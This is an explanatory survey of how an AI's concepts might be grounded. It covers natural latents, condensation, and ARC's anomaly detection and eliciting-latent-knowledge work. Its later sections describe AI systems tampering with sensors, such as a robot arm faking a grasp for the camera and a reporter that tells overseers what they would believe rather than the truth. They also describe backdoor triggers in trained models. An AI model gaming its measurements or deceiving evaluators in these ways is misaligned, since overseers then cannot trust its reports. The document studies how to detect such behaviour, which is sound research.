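A patient has a 50% chance of being in pain, and two sensors each report whether the patient is in pain. Each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. In Alice's model, the pain is the latent variable L. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know L, you learn nothing about one sensor's reading from the other's. Redundancy fails, because a single reading has a 10% chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.469 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about L.

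Bob's model therefore doesn't need to include pain. In it, the first sensor shows a random result and the second repeats it 82% of the time. Alice's model predicts the same, since both sensors are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so no record of the readings could be evidence for one model over the other. Bob's closest approximation to a law about pain is a law about the first sensor's reading, which is wrong about pain one time in ten.

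Now let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of readings, all with independent errors. The uncertainty that remains after one batch falls quickly as the batches grow:

| Readings in each batch | Uncertainty left about the pain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 bits |
| 3 | 0.138 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits |
| 100 | about 10⁻²³ bits |

With a hundred readings in each batch, redundancy holds almost exactly. Bob can still use the whole first batch as his latent, but anyone who has that batch can tell whether the patient is in pain by checking what most of the readings indicate.

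This works only because the errors are independent. Suppose instead that 10% of the time a single fault flips all two hundred readings, and that the sensors never err otherwise. The readings then always agree, and the natural latent is their shared value. The uncertainty about the pain stays at 0.469 bits however many readings we collect.

An approximate natural latent can also have a small average error but large errors in some cases. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 6% or so of coins that are almost fair, for which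 both sides are about equally likely to come up more often. As with the rounded sums in the causal abstraction example, the small average gives little assurance if an agent can choose which coins to flip.

### Condensation

An ethical law usually needs several concepts that are relevant to different parts of the data. For example, whether Anna is in the room may be relevant to every frame of a video, while her promise to Ben may be relevant to only a few. *Condensation*, Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory, covers many concepts at once. It is about how to file information so that people can answer typical questions by reading only a small part of it.

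The review *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Guests bring lists of questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The only burden counted is the amount of text the clerk fetches, so thinking and shelf space are ignored.

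Fluid mechanics and population dynamics, for example, both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains them, a clerk who gets questions about both subjects has to fetch the explanation twice. Putting the explanation in a third notebook with both tags avoids this.

In the version with probabilities, the questions become *given variables* and the notebooks become latent variables. Let Y_A be the notebook with the set of tags A. The cost of answering a set of questions B, which Eisenstat calls the *conditioned score*, is

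```
cost(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every notebook with all the tags in A and more),
          summed over every A that has a question in common with B
```

Each notebook counts only for the information it adds to the more widely tagged notebooks, because the clerk always fetches those too. The total counted for a set of questions can never be lower than the joint entropy of their answers. A filing system that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a *perfect condensation*.

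Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three more fair coins pick three words, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One filing system stores each word separately. Another files the topic once, tagged for all three words, and adds one bit for each word. A third files the topic under words 2 and 3 only, so the notebook for word 1 has to contain the whole word.

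| Question about | Words stored separately | Topic filed under all three | Topic filed under 2 and 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Word 1 and one other | 4 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| All three words | 6 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |

Only the second system is perfect. In this example, having one notebook per question makes the clerk fetch the topic twice for any two words, although a reader of Demski's review thought that such a system would always be perfect.

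Some data have no perfect condensation. Suppose the first two questions are how two fair coins landed and the third is whether they match. With a separate notebook for each answer, a guest who asks all three questions needs 3 bits, although the answers contain only 2. Keeping only the two coins' notebooks and tagging both with the third question as well reduces this to 2 bits, but a guest who asks only the third question then needs 2 bits instead of 1.

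### Why two good filing systems agree

Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables match. For any set of questions A, the notebooks whose tags include every question in A jointly contain exactly the same information in both systems.

Individual notebooks may still differ between Alice and Bob. Alice's extra bit for word 1 might separate "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw", while Bob's separates "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Either bit, together with the topic, identifies the word, but working out Alice's bit from Bob's requires knowing the topic. So carrying over a law about Alice's bit would require carrying over the topic too.

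The general result, the *objectivity theorem* (Theorem 6.8 in Eisenstat's paper), allows for imperfect systems. Take a concept W from Alice's system and choose several sets of given variables, B₁ to Bₖ. Let G be all of Bob's notebooks that bear on every one of those sets. Then H(W | G), the uncertainty about W for someone who reads G, is at most the sum of two kinds of error:

- how much uncertainty about W remains after seeing the answers in each set alone
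- how far Bob's notebooks for different sets depend on one another beyond the notebooks they have in common.

For two sets, this is the same inequality as the one for natural latents, except that two piles of Bob's notebooks replace X₁ and X₂, and the notebooks common to both piles replace M.

In Kirchner's example, let W be the topic and let each set contain one word. Any single word reveals the topic, so the errors of the first kind are zero. If Bob has a perfect system, the errors of the second kind are also zero, and his notebooks that bear on all three words must contain the topic. But if he files the topic under words 2 and 3 only, no notebook bears on both word 1 and word 2. His two piles still share 1 bit of information, so the bound is 1 bit, which guarantees nothing about the topic. That shared bit is also the extra bit a clerk has to read when a guest asks about those two words.

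The theorem assumes that both systems assign the same probabilities to the same given variables, and that a clerk can rebuild each answer exactly from the notebooks tagged with its question. Otherwise, Bob's notebooks can contain anything.

### How the theories fit together, and later corrections

Every exact natural latent L gives a perfect condensation. One notebook holds L and has all the tags, and a separate notebook for each given variable holds the information about that variable that L doesn't provide. Mediation ensures that these separate notebooks share no information, and redundancy ensures that L adds no information to the answers. Conversely, collecting all the notebooks with more than one tag from a perfect condensation gives something weaker than a natural latent. People can recover it when any one of the given variables is missing, but perhaps not from a single variable alone.

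So condensation is the more general theory, and it seems better suited to a law with concepts of different scope. It also keeps the information specific to each given variable, which a natural latent leaves out. But the agreement it gives between models is less tidy, as the two ways of completing the topic showed.

When the systems are imperfect, two concepts can be hard to tell apart if they bear on nearly the same observations. In a picture of a tree, the tree's general shape bears on many points and the position of a branch bears on fewer. If the branch takes up much of the tree, one agent may include information in "tree" that another includes in "branch". Eisenstat has since proposed stricter conditions, called *almost perfect condensation*, under which people can recover each concept from any sufficiently large share of the observations it bears on. If the concepts' scopes are also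 different enough, the concepts in two such systems should match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other.

These conditions no longer refer to the cost of answering questions, and Eisenstat left open how they relate to it. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a later post from a research fellowship, tries to connect the two by measuring how far a system's cost exceeds the minimum.

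Demski (2026), in *Condensation & Relevance*, addresses a flaw in the version of the theory that uses strings of 0s and 1s instead of probabilities. If each given variable is a single flip of the same biased coin, each result takes a whole bit to record, even if heads has a probability of 0.99999. Knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record, so there is no reason in the theory to include it as a concept. Grouping several flips into each given variable solves this, but it changes how the data are divided just to suit the method. Demski would rather allow symbols of different lengths, so that recording an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is almost zero for the likely result, but has not fully worked out this version.

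### When data determine their hidden causes

Statisticians study a similar question under the name *identifiability*. Latent variables are identifiable if all models of a given kind that fit the data have the same latent variables, apart from relabelling. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) applies this idea to human concepts, which it assumes correspond to directions in a model's internal representation.

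Latent variables are often not identifiable without further assumptions. Suppose two independent hidden quantities a and b, say pain and fatigue, both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Another model could use u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 instead. These are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and determine a and b, so they can produce the same data. In the second model, a law that limits pain would have no single variable to apply to.

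Varied data can distinguish the two models. If a second group of patients has a variance of 4 in pain and still 1 in fatigue, u and v have a covariance of 1.5 in that group. This rules out u and v if the hidden quantities must be independent in both groups. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove much more generally that hidden concepts can be identified from classes of data that are diverse enough, with no assumptions about the concepts' type or the form of the equations. If only some classes differ enough, comparisons between those classes can still identify some of the concepts.

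Designers can also make assumptions about how concepts combine. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways in producing the data than parts of different concepts do. For instance, the two halves of a dog would interact in more complex ways in an image than the dog and a nearby table. Brady and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct synthetic pictures of objects, with a penalty for interactions between its concepts. The network separated the objects about as well as networks with more explicit built-in assumptions about objects.

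These theorems usually cover only models of a particular kind. This limitation is serious for a designer because an agent may adopt a model of another kind. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, note that researchers have mostly proved the theorems separately for each family of models, and propose a common framework. Wentworth and Lorell allow Bob any latent that satisfies mediation, but they require more of Alice's concept.

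### Tests on trained language models

Kirchner tested the cost measure on language models, using up to 50,000 short passages of text. Kirchner recorded a model's internal activity at the last word of each passage, when the model had processed all of it, and then split the activity into features in three ways. The first used a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a large set of directions of which only a few are active for any one input. The second used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. The third chose directions at random, as a control.

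Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept, tagged it with the positions it correlated with, and calculated how much reading it saved compared with storing everything separately. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, each present 15% of the time, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It scored best when its features were active 15% of the time, although nobody had given it that figure. The other two methods scored much lower.

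The sparse autoencoder also did best on the first eight words of children's stories, though by smaller margins, both for a small four-layer model and for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The autoencoder's top feature responded to the opening "once upon a time there was a".

Principal component analysis scored highest on the last test, where the concept to find was which of 50 words came first in a prompt. Each prompt contained five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and GPT-2 small correctly predicted the second word as the next one 75% of the time. The sparse autoencoder used a separate feature for each word, such as "gym" or "pen", but the score counted only four features. Four such features provide about 0.56 bits of information about the word. The four from principal component analysis each responded to about 20% of the words, so they could provide up to 2.9 bits.

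A law about the first word would have to treat fifty of the sparse autoencoder's features as one concept, much as a law about anxiety had to cover both of CausalBridge's groups. Kirchner concludes more generally that a method scores well when the form of its features suits the concepts in the data.

The experiments did not test whether two good systems agree, which Kirchner calls the biggest gap. Someone could test this by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find.

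### What the agents must already share

All these guarantees depend on some prior agreement. Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. That is a strong assumption if an agent predicts better than the people who wrote its law. Wentworth and Lorell's partial answer is that Alice and Bob need to agree about only two parts of the world. A new theory of physics keeps the successful predictions of the theory it replaces, so natural latents over those predictions should survive.

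Agreement about what normally happens may also no longer hold once the agent acts. If a robot disconnects one batch of pain sensors, that batch no longer shows whether the patient is in pain. The guarantee covered only the readings that Alice and Bob both expected, and the robot can cause different ones.

The agents must also divide the world into the same parts. For example, suppose a biased die is rolled 1,000 times. If each roll is a separate part, the bias is far from redundant, because one roll gives little information about it. If the parts are the first 500 and the last 500 rolls, both give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so it is an approximate natural latent.

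According to Demski, Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. The given variables can be anything the agents already believe in. The agents must agree that these variables exist, but they need not agree on their values. Designers can partly settle how to divide observations by using the agent's sensors, which already separate one camera or moment from another.

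That may not be the right division for the concepts in a law. When Kirchner used random 12-word windows of web text, divided by word position, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing every word separately. Web text contains shared concepts, but they don't stay in fixed positions. Kirchner suggests dividing the text into grammatical units instead.

Even when the agents share all of this, the theorems guarantee only that a translation exists. Computing it might take impossibly long, for instance if Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of X₁. Generating a plausible X₁ from M would avoid decoding M by hand, but only if Bob's model can generate one in reasonable time. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

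Demski lists ignoring computing time as a limitation of condensation and also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. If clerks could use instructions to choose what to fetch, the most efficient system would have a separate compressed answer for every question and no shared concepts. Penalizing the use of shelf space would make shared concepts worthwhile again.

A commenter on the review asked why condensation should give any hope of solving the usual problems with interpreting AI systems. Demski replied that the theory provides some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways, and a framework for proving things about how they do it. The commenter asked how strong that evidence was, and was pessimistic about such mathematical theories because they rely on questionable assumptions and leave out important things such as computing time. The strength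 of the evidence depends on how closely real agents meet the theorem's conditions.

### Consent and property

Some concepts that matter ethically may not be natural latents. Suppose a surgeon asks a patient to consent to one of two operations, and she answers yes or no. Someone who has only her "yes" can't tell which operation she agreed to, and someone who has only the question can't tell whether she agreed. Her consent therefore fails redundancy when the question and the answer are treated as separate parts of the world.

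Ownership can fail the redundancy condition in a different way. A stolen bicycle may look and move exactly like one that its rider owns. If nobody catches the thief, the bicycle's later history may contain no evidence of who owns it.

One reply is that a law can use concepts built from natural ones. The question may be a natural latent over the surgeon's words and notes, and the answer a natural latent over the patient's words and signature. If so, Bob's model determines both, and therefore every function of the two, including whether the patient agreed to this operation. The designers would have to define consent as such a function, but every term in their definition would carry over to Bob's model.

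Another reply is that people deliberately make these facts redundant. Witnesses, signed forms and land registries store the same fact in several places, because other people need to rely on it. If a registry and the neighbours' behaviour both reveal who owns a field, ownership may be close to a natural latent.

But redundancy of this kind is a more reliable guide to what was recorded than to the fact behind it. A patient who signs under threat leaves the same form, the same notes and the same witness statement as one who signs freely. The threat works like the fault that flipped all two hundred sensor readings. The natural latent is then "she signed", but the law was meant to protect her when she signs without consenting.

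Demski allows given variables that nobody observes directly, so designers could include "she felt free to refuse" among them. But both agents would then need to have that variable already, and the shared concepts were supposed to solve the problem of finding it in an unfamiliar model.

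## Identifying an object as the cause of patterns in sensor readings

A natural latent can't distinguish a patient who signs a consent form under threat from one who signs freely if both leave the same records. But if an agent had to take the threat into account to predict the signature, its detailed model still contains the difference.

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a way to use such differences. It proposes defining an object as whatever normally causes a certain pattern in the sensor readings. The designers have to recognise the pattern, but they don't need to know what the object is made of.

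### Two sensors and a glider

Some scientists observe the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires whenever its cell is live. The scientists can't see any other cells and don't know the rules.

Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps (0.1% × 0.1%). This "A-B pattern" actually occurs on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B. They call it a glider, though they don't know that it consists of five live cells.

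They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose the model works by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells live, running the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputting what happens at the two sensors. It produces A-B patterns at the right rate, so something in it must correspond to the glider.

To find it, ARC looks for a *heuristic argument*, an estimate that treats events as independent until someone points out a mechanism that connects them. In the simplest estimate, all cells are independent, and the share of live cells falls from 10% to about 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. This is inaccurate because neighbouring cells soon become correlated and some debris never dies out. The estimate also includes no mechanism connecting A and B, so the expected rate of A-B patterns stays at 0.0001%.

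A better estimate adds a mechanism:

1. The five cells of a glider appear at the start. Five particular cells are all live with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider heading in the right direction has four phases, which gives about 0.004% per cell if we ignore the cells that must be dead.
2. The cells in the glider's path are probably empty, so nothing blocks it.
3. A glider moves one cell along the diagonal every four steps, so it reaches B 25 × 4 = 100 steps after it passes A.

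The estimate rises to about 0.004% of steps, which is forty times the rate for independent sensors and about 40% of the observed rate. It leaves out gliders that form later, which biases it downward, and underestimates the debris, which biases it upward. ARC did not refine it, because even this crude version includes the important mechanism.

### Turning the explanation into a detector

A scientist who read this explanation could see what a glider is. ARC wants a procedure that works even if no person can follow the explanation, which may be the case for a model with trillions of parameters.

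The explanation depends on a glider appearing and nothing getting in its way. When the model predicts a new A-B pattern, a program can check whether both events happened in that run of the model. If they did, the explanation *captures* the new case, and the program classifies it as a glider. If they didn't, the pattern had some other cause. This check is a grounding map from the states of the grid to "a glider passed" or "no glider passed", and it doesn't require anyone to write down the shape of a glider.

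This check is easy when the explanation is a short list of events. But when the explanation is a long chain of estimates about a neural network, it may be unclear what it means for the chain to capture a particular case. ARC was tentatively optimistic about this problem and thought it could be solved for at least one kind of heuristic argument.

### Coincidences, acorns and machines built to deceive

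A fuller explanation would include several causes of A-B patterns. ARC gives illustrative rates for three, including an "acorn", a small pattern that spreads outwards and might set off both sensors.

| Cause | Rate per step | Share of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A glider travels from A to B | 0.004% | 99.975% |
| Both sensors fire by coincidence | 0.0001% | None |
| An acorn between the sensors sets off both | 0.000001% | 0.025% |

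A detector that accepted every cause in the explanation would mistake coincidences and acorns for gliders. The scientists can exclude coincidences by asking for an explanation of the correlation between the sensors, because coincidences don't contribute to it. Acorns do, so the scientists also need a threshold.

Suppose an explanation must account for at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data. Every explanation that passes must include gliders but can leave out acorns. When a new A-B pattern occurs, the procedure searches for an explanation that passes the threshold but doesn't capture the new case. If it finds one, as it will for every acorn, it flags the case as possibly not a glider.

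The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, states the test more generally. If the possible causes don't overlap and cause k produces the pattern with probability p(k), then

```
a set S of causes is "plausibly good" if
    Σ p(k) over the causes in S  ≥  (1 − ε) × Σ p(k) over all causes

score of a new case = the smallest share of it that any plausibly good S explains
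```

The designers choose ε to be larger than the total probability of bad causes in the training data, and in the glider example they set it to 0.1%. The test also covers a machine built in the grid to convince the scientists that a glider has passed. As long as such machines produce less than 0.1% of the correlation in the training data, some explanation that meets the test leaves them out. The designers therefore have to know that deception was rare in their data, but they don't have to know what it looked like.

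The test can raise false alarms. ARC imagines that a billion equally common mechanisms keep a diamond looking the same on camera, and that ε is one in a billion. An explanation can then leave out any one of the mechanisms and still pass, so the procedure would flag every case.

A more serious problem is that someone could divide an explanation using an irrelevant fact. Suppose some combination of distant cells is live in the new case but almost never was in training. The explanation "gliders cause the pattern when those cells are not all live" covers nearly all the training data but not the new case. Every new case has some rare feature like this, so the procedure would always raise an alarm. ARC hoped to prevent this by starting from one explanation that doesn't mention the distant cells and allowing only explanations that are parts of it. It also considered counting an explanation as capturing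 a case whenever its steps still work there, even if one of its stated assumptions is false. ARC found both ideas plausible but didn't prove that either works.

### Gliders from an unusual source

A *glider gun* is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. If one forms by chance and sends gliders past A and B, the scientists would want to count every glider. But the explanation includes a glider forming at random at the start, and the gun's gliders didn't form that way. The procedure therefore flags all of them as anomalies, so it isn't the glider detector the scientists wanted.

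The training data could include glider guns if reliably labelled examples were available. ARC points out that they might not be, for instance if guns appear only in worlds with advanced AI systems that could tamper with the sensors and fool whoever labels the data.

This would be a serious fault in an agent that follows an ethical law. Suppose a hospital robot must keep patients healthy, and its training data include only patients who recovered naturally or with familiar drugs. If a new drug cured a patient, her pulse and temperature would be normal for an unfamiliar reason, so the robot would find her recovery as suspicious as faked monitor readings.

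### The latest common cause

A glider gun and a random arrangement of cells can both cause the sensor readings by producing a glider that passes A on its way to B. ARC proposes to identify the glider as the *latest common cause*, meaning the last event that both readings depend on.

The procedure then searches for an explanation of the correlation in the training data that also explains why A fired in the new case and why B fired in the new case, but does not explain why they fired together.

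For the glider gun, there should be no such explanation. Any explanation of why B fired has to follow the glider past A and along a clear path, and any explanation of the training data has to include the fact that a glider on a clear path past A produces an A-B pattern. Together these explain the new pattern, so the procedure accepts it. If one glider hits A and a different glider happens to hit B 100 steps later, the two firings can be explained separately, so the procedure flags the case.

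ARC applies the same reasoning to a diamond in a vault with a camera and a pressure plate. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, and an AI system now stops a thief in a new way. The original test might flag this as abnormal. With the extra requirements, the case should pass, because both readings still depend on the diamond being in place. But if a thief takes the diamond and falsifies both readings, an explanation can include the tampering with each sensor and leave out that the same thief did both. The correlation between the readings is then unexplained, and the procedure flags the case.

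Some cases are harder to predict. If a glider hits debris, starts to fall apart and then recovers by hitting more debris, ARC expects the procedure to reject it unless this was common in training. If special machinery clears the path ahead of a glider, ARC only hopes the procedure would accept it.

ARC wrote that it was "just not sure if it will work." One reason is that a correlation is a fact about many cases, so it's unclear what it means to explain one in a single case. ARC thought one kind of heuristic argument could make sense of that idea, but didn't know whether others could.

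The result also depends on the choice of sensors. If the camera and the pressure plate store their readings on the same computer, the latest common cause of the stored readings could be an event inside that computer, and the diamond would be an earlier cause. Designers need readings whose latest common cause is the thing the law is about. For a diamond, a camera and a scale with separate wiring might work. It is much less clear which readings would have a promise as their latest common cause.

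Another test for tampering would be to predict what happens if only part of a plan is carried out. Part of a tampering plan may leave a diamond on camera but no weight on the plate, whereas if part of an honest plan lets a thief take the diamond, the camera and the plate will both show that it's gone. However, a plan with 20 actions has over a million possible parts. And if a thief is attacking the sensors, part of an honest plan to defend them can also produce readings that disagree.

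### Two reporters with the same training score

ARC developed this approach for a problem it calls *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that don't show in the predictions. The main worry is *sensor tampering*, in which a system makes the readings look good without achieving what they were supposed to measure. Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* gives an example in which OpenAI researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball.

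*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a plan and outputs the video the vault's camera would record. People judge which videos look good, and the system searches for plans that lead to such videos. A plan that covers the camera with a picture of the diamond could score as well as one that stops a thief. But the predictor could hardly predict that video correctly without representing the picture in some way.

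So they add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes that people can judge with confidence and hope that it also answers correctly in harder scenes. Two very different reporters could come out of this training:

- The *direct translator* reads the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position of the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
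- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person who watched it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

Only the direct translator is a grounding map for diamonds. In the training scenes people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. But if a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way no person would notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 training scenes, the human simulator scores higher, because it matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 995.

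Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the scene truthfully. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who thinks of every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could help people understand more tricks, but the predictor might still use knowledge that people can't practically acquire. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model predicts best. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case they wouldn't know how to label the scenes.

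Christiano and colleagues also considered penalties that might favour the direct translator during training, and tried to find a counterexample to each:

| Penalty on a reporter for | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Being complex | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs | That model has a fixed size, while a direct translator may grow with the predictor |
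| Taking a long time | A human simulator has to reason from the video for every answer | The training scenes may be easy enough to make this quick |
| Using late stages of the prediction | A human simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, which any predictor provides | It could check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

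They thought the penalty on time was the more promising of the first two, because someone might construct training scenes in which simulating a person is slow. Their counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. They chose that standard because they wanted a method that would work in the worst case. They were unsure whether matching the predictor's concepts to human ones was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

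Defining "the diamond is safe" as the normal cause of the sensor readings avoids training a reporter on people's answers, so there are no answers for a human simulator to imitate. But this approach requires finding an explanation of the model's behaviour, which training a reporter doesn't.

### What counts as a strawberry

Eliezer Yudkowsky sometimes discusses how to get a very capable AI system to put a strawberry on a plate. ARC's approach defines a strawberry as the normal cause of observations that usually occur together, such as its shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. Something counts as a strawberry if it produces these observations and every explanation of 99.9999% of their correlation in the training data also explains them in the new case.

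A strawberry that a robot picks from a field should pass, though if robots have never picked strawberries before, this depends on the same unsolved problem as the glider gun. An imitation from a laboratory fails, provided that few imitations in the training data passed all the tests. A perfect atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry also fails. Its colour and flavour occur together because a machine copied them, and an explanation of the training data doesn't need such machines. Even a berry from a plant grown from a synthesised strawberry genome fails, because its genes occur together for an unusual reason.

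The ARC post says the verdict on the atomic copy first looked like a mistake and later seemed exactly right. The same reasoning is less attractive in an ethical law, because a child who developed from a synthesised human genome would not count as a person, and a law against killing persons would not protect her. To protect her, designers would have to define a person by something later in the causal chain than the origin of her genes, such as what she can feel or think. They would then need observations that pick out that later cause.

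### When the cause of the readings might be a simulator

Christiano also raised an objection to defining things as causes of an agent's inputs. An advanced agent might think that distant civilisations are simulating agents like itself. If it gives equal weight to one ordinary world and nine simulations, in all of which it would receive exactly the same inputs, it will conclude with 90% probability that its inputs come from a computer. A goal about "the cause of my pictures of strawberries" may then refer to part of that computer.

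By deciding what to simulate, the distant civilisations could influence what the agent takes to be the cause of its inputs, and so what its law refers to. They could do this without any contact with the agent, as long as it can predict them well enough to expect the simulations.

Choosing the latest common cause partly addresses the possibility that the agent is in a simulation. In a detailed simulation, a strawberry's colour and flavour both depend on a simulated strawberry, and the computer running the simulation is a more distant cause. The procedure would therefore pick the simulated strawberry, and the agent would act much as it would if the strawberry were real. This fails if the simulators write the agent's inputs directly, because then there is no simulated strawberry.

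The simulators might also behave normally for years and then change the inputs at an important moment. ARC discusses a predictor that accounts for this by changing its predictions at that moment. The unusual predictions would come from a different mechanism than the ordinary ones, so a working anomaly detector could flag them. This assumes that designers can separate the two mechanisms. If the predictor had been reasoning about simulators throughout its training, that reasoning would be part of the normal explanation too.

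### What researchers have built since

In 2022 ARC suggested testing the approach on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor fired 200 steps after the first, a single glider would have travelled from the first to the second. The test was to distinguish this from two separate gliders setting off the sensors 200 steps apart. ARC expected that ordinary training could solve such a simple case, but that solving it by finding explanations would be much harder.

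Nobody has carried out the full proposal in any system. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's 2026 account from the Alignment Research Center, explains that nobody has turned the idea of detecting abnormal reasons into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and that the work is "mostly on the back burner". In 2021, Christiano and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress or at least understand clearly why the problem was hard.

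ARC now works mainly on the explanations themselves. It has an algorithm that estimates a simple neural network's average output from its weights, more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. This result holds on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, and according to the same account, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use it.

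Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he still expects explanations to help define goals in terms of the causes of observed patterns, but he has spent little time on this recently because the main obstacle is probably finding any explanation at all. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10%. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that methods such as sparse autoencoders can identify which latent features are active in a network, but not which mechanisms are active, which is necessary for detecting an abnormal mechanism.

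*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets and tests simpler ways of detecting when good readings have a bad cause. One dataset consists of short computer programs in which a "vault" is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector each run some code, and then three measurements check the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other lines of code have fixed the shine and the description in advance, so all three measurements look good even though the diamond is gone.

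The training data contain 5,000 programs in which the measurements are always right and 20,000 in which they may not be. In the larger group, when all three measurements look good, the diamond is missing one time in five. Roger and colleagues tried to turn a language model that could predict the measurements into one that could tell whether the diamond was really there, without giving it the true answers for the larger group. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

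EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes another test, in which researchers trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". The detector's task was to identify which way the model was answering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that detectors did well on some tasks with such models, but none worked across all models and tasks.

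The strongest recent results are for *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. For example, an attacker might train an image classifier to answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start with a few trusted inputs that the model handles normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its error on each input changes. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, its errors on them should tend to rise and fall together. The model gives the same answer for a picture with a checkerboard and a picture of a real aeroplane, but its errors on the two are less closely related.

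Across seven attacks and four sets of images, the method had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it rated an input with a trigger as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time (chance is 50%). It also worked on models that attackers had altered to hide the trigger from detectors of internal activity.

This method can test whether a model gave an answer for its normal reason without first finding an explanation, but it doesn't identify any part of the model as the aeroplane. Keenan and colleagues also report early evidence that the method detects kinds of images the model wasn't trained on, which is useful to someone looking for anything abnormal. For a grounding map, this is the glider gun problem, because a new kind of aeroplane is still an aeroplane. In one of their tests, unfamiliar images and images with triggers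 formed separate clusters, so the method may be able to tell a new kind of object from a trick, but someone would still have to decide which clusters the law covers.

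## Recognising the same object and the same concept later on

An agent that has found persons in its detailed model also has to find them later. It may need to recognise an individual, such as Anna, whom it promised money last week. It may also need to recognise a concept after its model has changed, for instance when the new model has no variable like the one it used to read as "person".

To apply a law against killing, the agent needs only the concept of a person, because the law applies equally to Anna and Ben. The agent still has to follow a person for as long as the act lasts, because a killing changes one individual from alive to dead, but it doesn't have to know who she was last year. A promise, a debt or a punishment does depend on the past, because the agent has to repay the same person who lent the money, and a court has to punish the same person who committed the crime.

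### Why a world of objects requires re-identification

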